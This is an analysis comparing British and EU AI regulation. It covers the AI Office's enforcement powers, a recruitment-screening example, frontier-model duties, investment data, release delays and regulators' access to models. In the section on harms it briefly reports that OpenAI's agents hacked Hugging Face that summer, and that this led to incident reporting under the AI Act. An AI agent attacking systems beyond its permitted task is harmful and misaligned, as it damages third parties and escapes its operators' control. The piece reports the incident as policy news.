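The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where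 talking is not enough. Its daily practice is therefore closer to AISI's than the text of the Act suggests.

### The screening tool in both systems

In Britain, a company that supplies a retailer with software to rank job applicants does not have to prove to anyone that the software works, and the retailer bears most of the legal risk.

In December 2026, the AI Act required only a little more of a supplier in France than British law required of one in Britain. The French supplier could not sell employers a tool that reads applicants' emotions from their faces, which no British law specifically banned. If a chatbot interviewed applicants, they had to know it was a chatbot. Data protection law made a bigger difference. The EU still had the original Article 22 of the GDPR, so a French retailer could seldom let software reject applicants by itself, while a British retailer had been much freer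 to do so since February.

From December 2027 the French supplier will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The retailer will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the tool played, even if a manager made the final decision. The British safeguards on automated decisions do not apply when a manager made the final decision.

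The Act also has gaps. Suppliers will normally assess their own compliance, and a tool already on sale before the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Some users of high-risk AI must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, but this duty mainly covers public services, lenders and some insurers, so it would not apply to an ordinary retailer. The Commission was still taking comments on the template for these assessments in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

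When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verifying compliance. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with one screening tool can't spread that cost over many products as a large supplier can, but the Act allows the smallest companies to use simpler quality management systems.

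### A frontier model in both systems

The two systems already differ a good deal for frontier developers. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most leading developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to do this. Those that haven't, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply.

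In Britain the same company has none of these duties. Taxpayers pay for AISI's tests, and the company contributes staff time. The EU expects developers to pay for their own evaluations and for the people who write up the evidence.

The EU AI Act's main advantage would come after release, when officials could order a developer to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. The Act does not require developers to get approval before release or guarantee that the AI Office can test a model first.

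The Act may not reach models that a company keeps out of Europe. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says it is unclear whether the Act would cover a model blocked in the EU if someone used it to hack systems there. Neither the British nor the European system would therefore have guaranteed a test of Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations.

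### Investment and new companies

Britain attracts more AI investment than any EU country. The figures below come from OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*:

| Measure | Britain | EU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for AI companies, 2025 | $13.8 billion | $15.8 billion, whole EU | OECD |
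| Private AI investment, 2025 | $5.9 billion | France $4.4 billion, Germany $3.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $34.1 billion | Germany $17.2 billion, France $15.6 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 172 | Germany 92, France 84 | Stanford HAI |
| Start-up funding in all sectors, third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 billion | Germany $5 billion, France $4.8 billion | Dina |

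The first row is striking because the EU has more than six times as many people as the UK. But three deals made up about half of the British total, and one of the two estimates of British investment in 2025 is more than twice the other, so the comparison depends heavily on what is counted.

Britain's lead over Germany in private AI investment is also older than the AI Act. From 2013 to 2024, Britain attracted more than twice as much as Germany, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025, the first full year after the Act entered into force, it attracted about one and a half times as much. If the Act were driving investors to Britain, the lead should have grown. A few large deals can change one year's ratio, so the drop doesn't show that the Act helped Germany, but it counts somewhat against the claim that Britain leads because its rules are lighter.

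The number of British AI companies rose by 85% in two years to more than 5,800, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025). Almost none of the EU's AI duties applied in those years either.

### Adoption and release delays

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The Office for National Statistics put the British figure at 23% that autumn, but its survey also includes smaller companies. The gap between EU countries is far larger. About 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones, although the EU's AI Act applies in both countries. Skills, income and the kinds of businesses a country has must therefore have affected AI use much more than the Act has so far.

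Smith argues that regulation already delays British access to frontier models, citing the 7% of releases that companies delayed or withheld in Britain. The figure for the EU was 11%. The main cause was data protection law, which is similar in both places. GovAI thinks the gap probably arose because EU regulators enforced that law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, which fits this explanation. A British AI law would not necessarily cause similar delays if its regulator gave clear answers quickly.

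### Regulators' access to models

AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. At that point, German cyber security officials had learned from talks with Anthropic how the model worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, while AISI had tested that model before release.

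Britain moved faster than the EU and probably had more expertise. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, but just over 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AISI had 100 or more technical specialists.

For most of those five months, though, the AI Office could not legally demand a model. Its powers began on 2 August, and ENISA got Mythos 5 the following month. The Commission has not said whether the new powers or political pressure led to this. The AI Office is not known to have forced any developer to hand over a model, so nobody knows how quickly it could do so if a company resisted.

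### Harms and public trust

No official body counts AI harms the same way in Britain and the EU, so only individual cases can be compared. Britain acted sooner on tools that digitally undress people in pictures. Supplying one has been a crime in Britain since June 2026, while AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives December as the start of the EU's ban.

The EU handled that summer's agent incidents better than Britain did. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office later found the information volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more. It also reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. In Britain, the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking ministers which reporting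 rules would apply.

Older cases suggest that enforcement matters as much as the wording of a law. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the national tax office €2.75 million for misusing data on people's nationality when checking childcare benefits. The Home Office withdrew its visa tool without being fined, although both countries had the same data protection law while the tool was in use. The Dutch fine still came too late for thousands of families whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud.

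Evidence on public trust is the most limited. Most British people say that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but the survey did not ask people in other countries about Britain. Neither result shows that the AI Act has made Europeans trust AI more. Some of the Act's duties have not yet taken effect, so few Europeans can have noticed them.

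### Why regulation can't take the credit or the blame

Britain has several advantages unrelated to AI rules. American investors and researchers can work there in English, and half of the venture capital in Britain comes from the United States, according to Business Chief's *UK Companies Lead the Way in AI Leadership*. EU start-ups have to raise money across fragmented national markets, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that the EU fix this first. According to Stanford HAI, British governments committed about $1.6 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, more than three times as much as German governments did.

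Other differences work against Britain. Its industrial electricity prices are among the highest in the developed world, which matters a great deal for data centres. Brexit made it harder to sell to the EU and hire people from it, though it also allowed Britain to stay outside the AI Act. Nobody has separated these effects from the effect of regulation, and the EU's most expensive AI rules do not yet apply.

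An expected law can still change behaviour. An investor deciding in 2025 whether to back a screening tool in Paris might have worried about the high-risk duties even though they were years away. The investment figures would include that effect but can't show its size.

### British companies under EU rules

The AI Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The EU buys about two-fifths of British exports, so many British AI companies will have to comply whatever Parliament does. The supplier of the recruitment tool would need an EU representative and the same technical records as its French competitor. It could keep a cheaper version for Britain, but maintaining two versions might cost more than it saves.

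If the supplier sold one version everywhere, British applicants would benefit from its bias checks. But they would not get the right to an explanation from a British retailer hiring in Britain, and no British regulator could enforce the European duties. Companies that sell only in Britain avoid the cost of those duties. Britain's lighter rules are therefore worth most to companies without European customers, and much less to the exporters that ministers usually have in mind.

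The risk assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic write for the EU may make their models safer for British users, but the British government has no right to see those assessments.

### If the British model has worked

Defenders of Britain's approach can point to AISI, the best AI testing institute in Europe, which was built in three years without a statute. It found dangerous weaknesses in models before release, which companies then fixed, and it usually saw new models before any EU body did. Investment stayed high, and people in Britain rarely had to wait for important models. The EU wrote detailed rules for high-risk systems and then had to postpone them because the standards and authorities were not ready. On this view, Britain was right to build expertise first and avoid rules it would soon have had to rewrite.

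Anyone making this argument has to explain why AISI's access depended on decisions in Washington in September 2026, why Britain's investment lead is older than the difference in rules, and how much British users benefit from safety work that companies do for the EU. Building expertise first is a good reason to delay a law for a year or two, but it is less convincing after three years of testing. It also does little for people treated unfairly by ordinary software such as recruitment tools, which AISI does not test.

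### If it has not

Critics can reply that Britain has the expertise but can't act on it. The EU has the power to demand evidence and withdraw a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes secure channels for whistleblowers and complaints. Light rules haven't given Britain an independent frontier developer either. France has Mistral, which signed the EU's code and still raised €3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the largest venture round ever for a European company, according to Dina.

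These critics have to explain why the EU waited so long for Mythos and why its AI Office had not used its strongest powers by December. They also have to show that a rejected applicant in Paris will be better off when the high-risk duties apply, since the supplier will assess its own compliance and many older tools will be exempt. Britain has the advantage in practical experience with frontier AI, and the EU's advantage will remain mostly one of legal powers until the AI Office orders a reluctant developer to change or withdraw a model.
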